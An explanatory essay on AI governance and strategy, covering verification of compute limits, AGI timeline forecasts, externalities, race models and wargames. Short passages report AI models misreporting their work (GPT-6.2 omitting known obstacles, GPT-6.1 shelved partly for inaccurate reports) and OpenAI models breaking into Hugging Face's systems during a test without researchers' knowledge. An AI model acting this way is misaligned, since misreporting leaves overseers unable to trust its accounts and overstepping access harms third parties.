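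OpenAI also had to consider its rivals, who could use a delay to take its customers. Earlier in September, the chief executives of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had both called for slower AI development. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after announcing that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the two companies as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers and notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. It does not say that competition determined the date.

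OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared the same day. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of inaccurate reporting, but the quoted finding doesn't compare GPT-6.2 with that model. OpenAI judged the remaining problem acceptable, though a regulator with the same results might have made the company delay the release.

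### Technical work that supports governance

Some technical research is meant to help institutions rather than make any particular AI system safer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. The paper treats this work as part of AI governance, distinct from safety research, which tries to improve AI systems directly. For example, a better way to train a model to respect its authorised limits would be safety research, while a reliable way for outside auditors to test a model without seeing its inner workings would be technical AI governance.

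Such work can alert officials to a problem, help them choose between policies, or give them a way to enforce a rule. For example, policymakers have shown interest in watermarks, hidden signals that identify content as AI-generated, but Reuel and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods would achieve what policymakers want.

Verification, the ability to check claims about how developers build AI systems and how those systems behave, is one of the main topics in this area. States that agree to limit AI training need it if they are unwilling to open their laboratories to one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists three components that such agreements need: rules, an institution to enforce the rules and settle disputes, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and on-site inspections.

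The rules might include a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. The states could define it by the total number of calculations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), or by speed, measured in FLOP per second. The choice affects what inspectors can miss. Take chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If a developer runs 10,000 of them at full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is:

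10^15 × 10^4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 8.64 × 10^25 operations

With 1,000 chips, the developer would reach the same total in 1,000 days. A limit on speed could apply to the larger cluster but not the smaller one. A limit on total operations would cover both, but inspectors would have to know how long each cluster had been running and what it had been doing. Reuel and colleagues list verifying chip locations and verifying computing workloads as open problems. Inspectors need to verify workloads as well as locations because the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve customers of a permitted one.

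The limits of verification also restrict what diplomats can usefully propose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that arms control proposals often focus on specific, well-defined capabilities because AI software is hard to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for early research on verification, with two-state pilots that could later grow into a wider system.

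Even a reliable inspection tool would leave most of the strategic questions open. A state could still refuse to admit inspectors, for example. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the value of a technical mechanism depends on whether it is meant to support industry self-regulation, national regulation, an agreement between two states, or a multilateral treaty with its own inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only technical feasibility and leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, any of which could prevent an agreement.

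The tools also carry risks. Reuel and colleagues note that chip monitoring could reveal large private AI projects but also allow unreasonable surveillance of people who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes. They warn against relying only on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values.

Verification research fits Dafoe's mutually exclusive categories if people classify work by its purpose, because checking compliance with a treaty is a governance task whatever tools it requires. Classifying work by skills would make the categories overlap, since both fields need experts in computer security, cryptography and machine learning.

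### Whether the boundary is artificial or harmful

Some critics reject the separation between technical and social questions. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) argues that AI systems are part of institutional and social networks, so alignment researchers have to ask whose intentions developers encode and whose interests the systems serve. On this view, it is a mistake to expect researchers to solve alignment first and society to deal with the politics afterwards.

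The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra give this objection some support. Whether an agent has exceeded its authorised scope depends on what someone authorised as well as on how the agent behaves, so engineers can't test for overreach until somebody decides what the agent may do without asking.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from disasters involving earlier technologies, calls the current division of authority "a recipe for disaster". It argues that researchers, developers and journalists turn to an unrepresentative technical elite for answers to problems caused by that elite's own inventions, while sidelining experts in systems safety, who study how people, machines and organisations produce accidents together. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance research, blames reactive and piecemeal safety efforts on a tendency to treat governance as an afterthought.

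One reply is that the two kinds of work reduce the same risk in different ways. According to *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), alignment research tries to make harmful actions rarer and less severe, while governance shapes incentives, standards and authority. The paper also recommends limits that stop local errors from becoming irreversible on a much larger scale. For example, an agent that wrongly tries to delete a company's records will do less damage if a person must approve the deletion first. Engineers can build the approval step, but managers have to give that person enough time and authority to refuse.

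This reply justifies dividing the work between the two fields, but not assigning every question wholly to one of them. Finding out why a model has become less truthful requires people who understand its training, while deciding whether the public should see the results requires knowledge of law, politics and the interests at stake. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because people with technical expertise can end up making social choices for everyone else. For example, OpenAI both ran the internal tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and decided what counted as passing. It held the model back, but that does not answer the complaint, because the company could have chosen a lower standard.

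## Why the field is treated as urgent

People who work on AI strategy worry that developers and governments will soon face much larger decisions than the one about GPT-6.1 Astra, with no better preparation. Dafoe imagines that, a year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months, which might include hacking, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research. The laboratory would not know which abilities would come first, how hard it would be to make them safe, or which rules would lead to a good outcome for the world. Research that began only then might well finish too late.

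The argument for starting earlier has five premises:

1. Transformative AI may arrive soon.
2. Its effects may be extreme.
3. Many of the harms would fall on other countries and later generations, so companies and states spend too little on preventing them.
4. Laws, treaties and competent institutions take years to build.
5. Some early choices will be very hard to reverse.

The conclusion is that people should work on the transition now, before anyone knows when it will come. Dafoe's agenda contains the first three premises, and Brundage's older careers guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, adds versions of the other two.

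The argument does not require catastrophe to be likely. Dafoe says his focus on extreme risks does not imply that they are probable, or even that they matter most. He focuses on them partly because risks often need earlier attention than opportunities, and partly because markets are less likely to deal with them.

### When transformative AI might arrive

Dafoe's agenda put the chance of AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power at about 10% within a decade and 25% within two. He took these figures from a 2016 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance of machines better than humans at all tasks. Less capable AI could also meet his threshold, so the figures probably understated the chance he was describing. He also cautioned that the respondents were not expert forecasters, and that nobody knew how well their probabilities matched events.

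Newer forecasts run from 2027 to the end of the century. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, covers the latest round of the same survey series, run by the research group AI Impacts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised its forecasts in November.

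| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, late 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same researchers | People could automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
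| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| The same forecasters | AI matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Researchers' forecasts in the AI Impacts survey differ by 56 years depending on whether the question is about machines doing every task or every job. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile, and the survey team is not sure why they differ so much. The forecast date for all tasks has still moved earlier in every round, from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in late 2024. Only 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and the team thinks its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies.

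Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if it does arrive by then, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, close to the 25% by 2038 in Dafoe's agenda. The panel therefore takes an early arrival seriously, even though its median date is 2050.

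The AI Futures Project reasons from the speed at which AI is already helping programmers. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a developer would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the AI Futures Project published a simple model of how to reach such a date. If AI makes programmers *s* times as fast, the model assumes that *s* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder:

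log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The estimate of the present speed-up is uncertain because it relies partly on AI company staff's reports of their own productivity. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of programmers, though it thought the result was too low. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and starting from 1.04 would move it to about April 2030. Uncertainty about the present speed-up can therefore shift this forecast by about two years, which is too little to explain a gap of two decades.

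The forecast dates moved much earlier after METR published a report on 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. They based this on scores on well-specified tests. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by any multiple between 1.3 and 3. Lifland's median date for an AI system that could replace human AI researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027.

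Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed, concern only AI research. An AI system could be superhuman at designing other AI systems and still lack what it needs to excel at law, medicine or engineering, such as data that someone has to collect in those fields. Tadepalli also thinks some of the acceleration may come from more computing power for experiments rather than from AI's help.

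Much of the disagreement comes from this step from AI research to everything else. The AI Futures Project treats it as another research problem, which automated researchers would solve quickly. People with longer timelines usually expect slow real-world work to delay it. The forecasts also differ in their policy assumptions and in when they were made. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey six months before METR's report appeared.

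Experts disagree even when they answer identical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable, though every group had shortened its estimates. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months. The premise that transformative AI may come soon is well supported, but the claim that it will come in 2027 depends on a contested theory and on data that few people have seen.

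### How extreme the effects could be

Portfolio reports that the median AI researcher in the late 2024 survey gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. About a quarter of respondents put it at 25% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how large AI's effects would be, whether good or bad. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Most of them (57.5%) also expected AI to be somewhat or very positive for the United States over the next 20 years, which means that many people expect enormous change but not disaster.

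In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask for the evidence and ignore the number. They think the same standard should apply to estimates of extinction from AI, which no tested model or method supports. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's intuition is not enough.

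This is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The argument for extreme effects has to rest on specific mechanisms, such as the four sources of catastrophe in Dafoe's agenda. A survey gives readers who find those mechanisms implausible little reason to change their minds.

### Why companies and states may do too little

Dafoe describes the main risks as negative externalities, which are harms to people other than those responsible. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected harm spread evenly around the world. A developer that would bear 1% of the harm saves only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to pay. A country with 5% of the world's population saves $500 million and might also refuse. If each acts alone, the measure may go unfunded even though it is worth ten times its cost. Counting future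 generations makes the shortfall in safety spending larger, because they can't vote, sue or choose another supplier.

In a small example from July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Hugging Face could at least complain, negotiate or go to court, which would be much harder for people in another country or another century.

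However, the larger the risk, the less externalities explain why a government spends little on reducing it. For a country of 300 million people, a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone means 3 million expected deaths at home. That would justify heavy spending even by a government that cared only about its living citizens. A government that still spends little probably doubts the estimate or its own ability to change the outcome, so better evidence might change its policy even if its concerns stayed the same.

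Few people have worked on the problem. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke guessed in 2022 that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 500 people worked full-time on non-technical AI safety, a fivefold increase from about 100 in 2022. He counted people regardless of their motives, so comparing his 2025 figure with Clarke's would exaggerate the growth. For macrostrategy alone, 80,000 Hours guessed "probably only dozens", which suggests that most of the new people do more practical work.

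Spending on AI itself is far larger. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of Council on Foreign Relations essays by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, cites a projection that American cloud companies would spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. If each of McAleese's 500 people cost $200,000 a year, their work would cost $100 million, one six-thousandth of that sum. Society spends little on the subject by comparison, but the ratio doesn't show how much more it could usefully spend. Open Philanthropy's difficulty in finding good grants suggests that a lack of money was not the only constraint.

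The argument that the field is neglected has also weakened since 2018, when Dafoe called scholarly attention to the subject negligible. By autumn 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development, and newspapers were covering the possibility of human extinction. Public attention has grown much faster than the number of people who study what to do about advanced AI.

### Slow institutions and lasting choices

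The European Union's AI Act shows how long legislation can take. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and its requirements for high-risk systems were due to take full effect in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of these requirements are now due to apply more than six years after the proposal.

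Voluntary arrangements can move much faster. Anthropic let METR's researchers in for 11 weeks and has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. But Mother Jones points out that companies decide whether to grant such access, while legal requirements for independent audits are developing slowly. A company can therefore withdraw its cooperation when outsiders most need it.

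Institutions may also get less warning than they expect. Forethought (2026) describes "compute extrapolation", in which a model keeps improving at a task as users give it far more computing power than it had for any such task in training. A model that testers find harmless at ordinary levels of spending might produce a dangerous result for a wealthy user who spends a thousand times as much on one problem. Its abilities would in effect have grown without a new release to alert regulators.

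How soon work on an institution must start depends on how long it takes to build and when AGI arrives. For a law that takes seven years, legislators could start in 2043 if AGI arrives in 2050, but would have to start by 2032 if it arrives in 2039. If AGI arrives in 2027, it is already too late for such a law, and effort should go into quicker measures such as company commitments or emergency powers. Very short timelines make the problem more urgent but weaken the case for slow institution-building. Clarke argues that very long timelines would probably justify giving this work a lower priority.

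Some early choices last longer than others. Brundage thinks some questions are easier to settle before people have fixed views or financial interests in the answers. But American chip export policy has changed direction several times since 2022, so a bad rule can be reversed. Other actions are much harder to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. A government that has used AI to remove its opponents won't readily let them return to power.

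### What can wait for better AI

Advanced AI might itself help with these problems, but people may need to start working on them before it arrives. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, the almost seven years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to about eight months. Politicians and courts would still need time to deliberate, so new dangers could arrive faster than people could respond to them.

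MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to later, more capable AI systems. This makes sense if a problem will arise only after those systems are available and if no important option disappears in the meantime. A plausible example is how to safely use a technology that superintelligence might invent in the 2040s, since those systems could work on the problem before anyone needed an answer.

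Other problems can't wait. A group could use AI to seize power before trustworthy AI systems can help prevent it, and might then control what those systems do. Alignment can't simply be left to superintelligence either, because people would first need grounds to trust it. Some agreements are easier to reach early, because a state has more to gain from promising to share AI's benefits before it knows who will lead than once it is far ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to the ownership of resources in space and the rights of digital minds, where early rules could shape what follows.

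Their argument makes the case for urgency more selective by favouring problems with early deadlines over those that are merely important. It also gives people a reason to speed up useful applications of AI, such as tools for forecasting and negotiation, so that these are available before the worst dangers arrive. The tools would have to be honest, however, and GPT-6.2's incomplete reports on its own work are a reason for caution.

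### The view that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually rather than suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Hospitals or banks that want to use AI for important decisions likewise need tests, trained staff and someone to take responsibility for mistakes.

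On this view, governments will have time to learn, and drastic measures are themselves dangerous. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies could concentrate power and leave society less able to cope with failures. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society more resilient whether or not AI turns out to be extraordinary.

Some evidence from 2026 supports them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. He finds that from June to October, the length of tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicts. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but it relied on well-specified tests, the kind of evidence that Naam considers misleading.

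Slow adoption offers less protection where the developer is also the user. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within days, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Military and criminal uses may need only one willing organisation, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so before they had spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against forecasts that AI will transform ordinary work within a year or two than against dangers that could begin inside a few laboratories or armed forces.

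### The risk of acting too early

Another objection came from within the field. In 2017 many people working on AI strategy thought it was a mistake to promote concrete policies, apart from a few robust recommendations, before the strategic picture was clear. Nobody could say with confidence whether the world would benefit from a national AI laboratory, looser intellectual property rules or strict liability for accidents. Mistakes could also be hard to reverse, because legislators who have just passed a law rarely pass its opposite, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. These strategists advised doing the research first while building skills and influence.

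The disagreements Muehlhauser found in 2021 show that clarity did not come quickly. Waiting to think makes more sense when everyone else waits too, but governments and companies meanwhile made decisions about chip exports, model releases and military uses, so researchers who held back did not keep those options open.

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that there will be an AI system able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Few irreversible policies would pass both tests. Measures that produce information or preserve options, such as audits, incident reporting and stronger security at AI companies, do better. The redactions in METR's report are a reason to start on these measures early, because outsiders may not get the evidence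 they need to settle the larger questions unless someone has the authority to demand it.

### Present harms

Some critics say attention to extreme futures comes at the expense of people AI is already harming, for example through biased decisions, surveillance or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of this view. They think a culture centred on superintelligence and extinction works against a broader idea of safety, and they want a movement with room for many concerns.

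In his guide, Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work at the time dealt with the highly capable systems of the future, while work on subjects such as driverless cars and drones was larger and growing faster. But he conceded that people working on existing problems can be more certain that the problems are real and that they are helping.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether attention to existential risk reduces public concern about present harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured opinions, and critics may still be right that existential risk diverts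 money and legislators' time from present harms, since both are more limited than public concern.

How much work on current harms competes with work on extreme risks depends on the policy. Independent auditors can test for both discrimination and dangerous hacking skills, and a duty to report incidents would cover a break-in whether readers see it as an ordinary crime or a warning about loss of control. But a research grant for verifying a future treaty does not help someone denied a loan by a faulty system. A funder then has to choose, based on how likely the extreme outcomes are and how much early work could reduce them.

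## How the research is done and how far it can be trusted

There have been no earlier transitions to advanced AI, so researchers in AI strategy have to work indirectly. They break vague questions into clearer ones, build mathematical models, run role-playing exercises, study earlier technologies and make forecasts, and each of these methods can go wrong in a different way.

### Breaking up a vague question

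In 2017 the researcher Ben Garfinkel gave an example of a question that needs disentanglement research. He asked which AI development scenarios are plausible and how their implications for policy differ. The scenarios range from steady, piecemeal improvement, like that of industrial technology in the nineteenth century, to a jump from roughly the systems of the day to systems more capable than people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought the real transition would probably look like neither extreme. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had each described a different path, and they had struggled to explain their views to one another, partly because terms such as "AGI" were vague.

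Researchers can make progress on Garfinkel's question by splitting it into smaller ones for different specialists: how fast capabilities will improve, whether they will improve in every field at once, how many developers will keep up with the leader, and how much outsiders will be able to see. Garfinkel hoped for a classification of scenarios clear enough that people could say a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. For example, a licensing law that takes years to pass would suit only the gradual scenarios.

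This method's main weakness is that nobody can check the result against data. A good classification seems obvious once someone has produced it, but a bad one may too. The method is also hard to teach. In 2017 a recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute knew of no good sign that a person could do such work other than having already done it.

A classification can also separate scenarios by the wrong feature, and researchers then have to divide them again and reconsider which policies suit each one. For example, Garfinkel's extremes differ mainly in speed, but METR's and Naam's findings suggest that AI may be advancing much faster on some kinds of task than on others.

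### A mathematical model of a race

Researchers can sometimes turn a narrow enough question into mathematics. The best-known model in the field, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as planned with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

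A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. The second team therefore compares two expected payoffs:

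- Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ, the chance that its own, less safe AI works.
- Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out the algebra, but their result follows from setting the two payoffs equal:

*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), so *s* = Δ/*e*

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, because if it were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking it. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader chooses complete safety.

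With a lead of 0.3 and the highest enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The teams' capabilities are the same in both cases, but with lower enmity the second team minds losing less, so the leader has less reason to fear it.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

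| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

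More surprisingly, the risk in this model is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, because a leader that discovers a close rival will cut its precautions. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other numbers, as the last two rows show. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust or merging projects, and they warn that secrecy could make that trust harder to build.

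### How later models changed the results

Several of these results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, the chance that the better performer wins depends on how "decisive" the race is, which they represent by a number *m*. If one state's performance is 0.3 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is:

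1 / (1 + e^(−0.3*m*))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The state wins 57% of the time if *m* = 1 and 95% if *m* = 10. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees victory.

This change largely reverses the warning about information. When states learn one another's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger, making public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge, unless the race is highly decisive. A government that took the 2013 result as a reason to let developers keep secrets might have made the race more dangerous.

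Later work also makes the value of a large lead less clear. In the 2013 model, a bigger lead never makes the leader less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before they know how to reduce its risks, finds that a lagging state usually holds back if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this second model as showing that a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

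Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond to a rival. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that this leaves out what firms can observe and how they might coordinate over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

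A simple case shows why purely selfish firms might slow down. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms went at full speed, but safety advances only half as fast as the firms could. Slowing to match the pace of safety would reduce their profit growth by about 10 percentage points a year. If the risk from racing is constant, both firms are better off slowing to that pace whenever the risk exceeds about 10% a year.

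Each firm might still gain by pulling ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms will race if the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

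*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to states. In its model, a state can either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, each will pause out of self-interest. If they think it would be less bad than that, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while its rival races. In the 2013 model's terms, a state that comes to see disaster as much worse than defeat has lower enmity, so the effect runs in the same direction in both models.

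Roussel and colleagues then argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, citing open letters and opinion polls. The letters and polls are weaker evidence than the mathematics, since neither shows what the leaders of the United States and China believe. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

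Models can also help people choose between remedies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons for developers to move quickly: they prefer earlier rewards, they don't bear all of the harm from a disaster, and they want to beat their rivals. Merging two companies would end the competition between them, but the new company could be just as impatient, and others could still bear most of the harm from a disaster.

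All these results depend on quantities that nobody has measured. No one knows the value of *e* for OpenAI and Anthropic, or for the American and Chinese governments, and it may change with the people in charge. A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and sometimes that a popular argument depends on an assumption its supporters hadn't noticed, but it can't give the probability of an actual disaster.

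### Whether people race as the models predict

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more right away. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

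Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players facing a higher maximum risk would choose Safe more often. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The paper's title comes from analyses they ran after these predictions failed. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with nearly double the odds in the fullest statistical models. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those ahead. The evidence for this second pattern is fragile, because the main effect of race position was barely significant in one of those models (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

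The experiment supports the idea that people respond to a rival's behaviour. However, a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a disaster in the models affects everyone. Companies also have boards, lawyers and safety staff who may restrain the chief executive or push for more speed.

Some critics worry about the effects of studying AI as a race. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it encourages people to cut corners and makes cooperation harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the race models well, and Armstrong and colleagues had thanked him for discussing theirs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

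Politics can also influence research. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world as an example of the view that the prize could be enormous. A researcher who builds that view into a model will find strong reasons to race, and a politician can then cite the result.

Talk of a race plausibly causes some racing, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment can't measure this effect because every participant was in a race. A better test would give people the same choices and payoffs but describe them to one group as a race and to another as a joint project. But avoiding the word "race" would not remove real competition for customers or military power. The newer models can help officials find conditions under which rivals would hold back.

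### Playing out the future

Role-playing exercises let people respond to events that a modeller didn't foresee. One such exercise, Intelligence Rising, began informally, and researchers turned it into a structured game at workshops in Oxford in 2019 and 2020. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

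Four teams usually take part, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep its policy actions or its research secret. All the teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have done, and a facilitator works out the results, sometimes by rolling dice. As research advances, teams unlock new products and dangers. The most advanced systems in the game are what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call radically transformative, meaning that they change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

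Some events happened again and again:

- Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it in their own research.
- Teams stole model weights or research secrets, and a late theft could overturn a lead built over the whole game.
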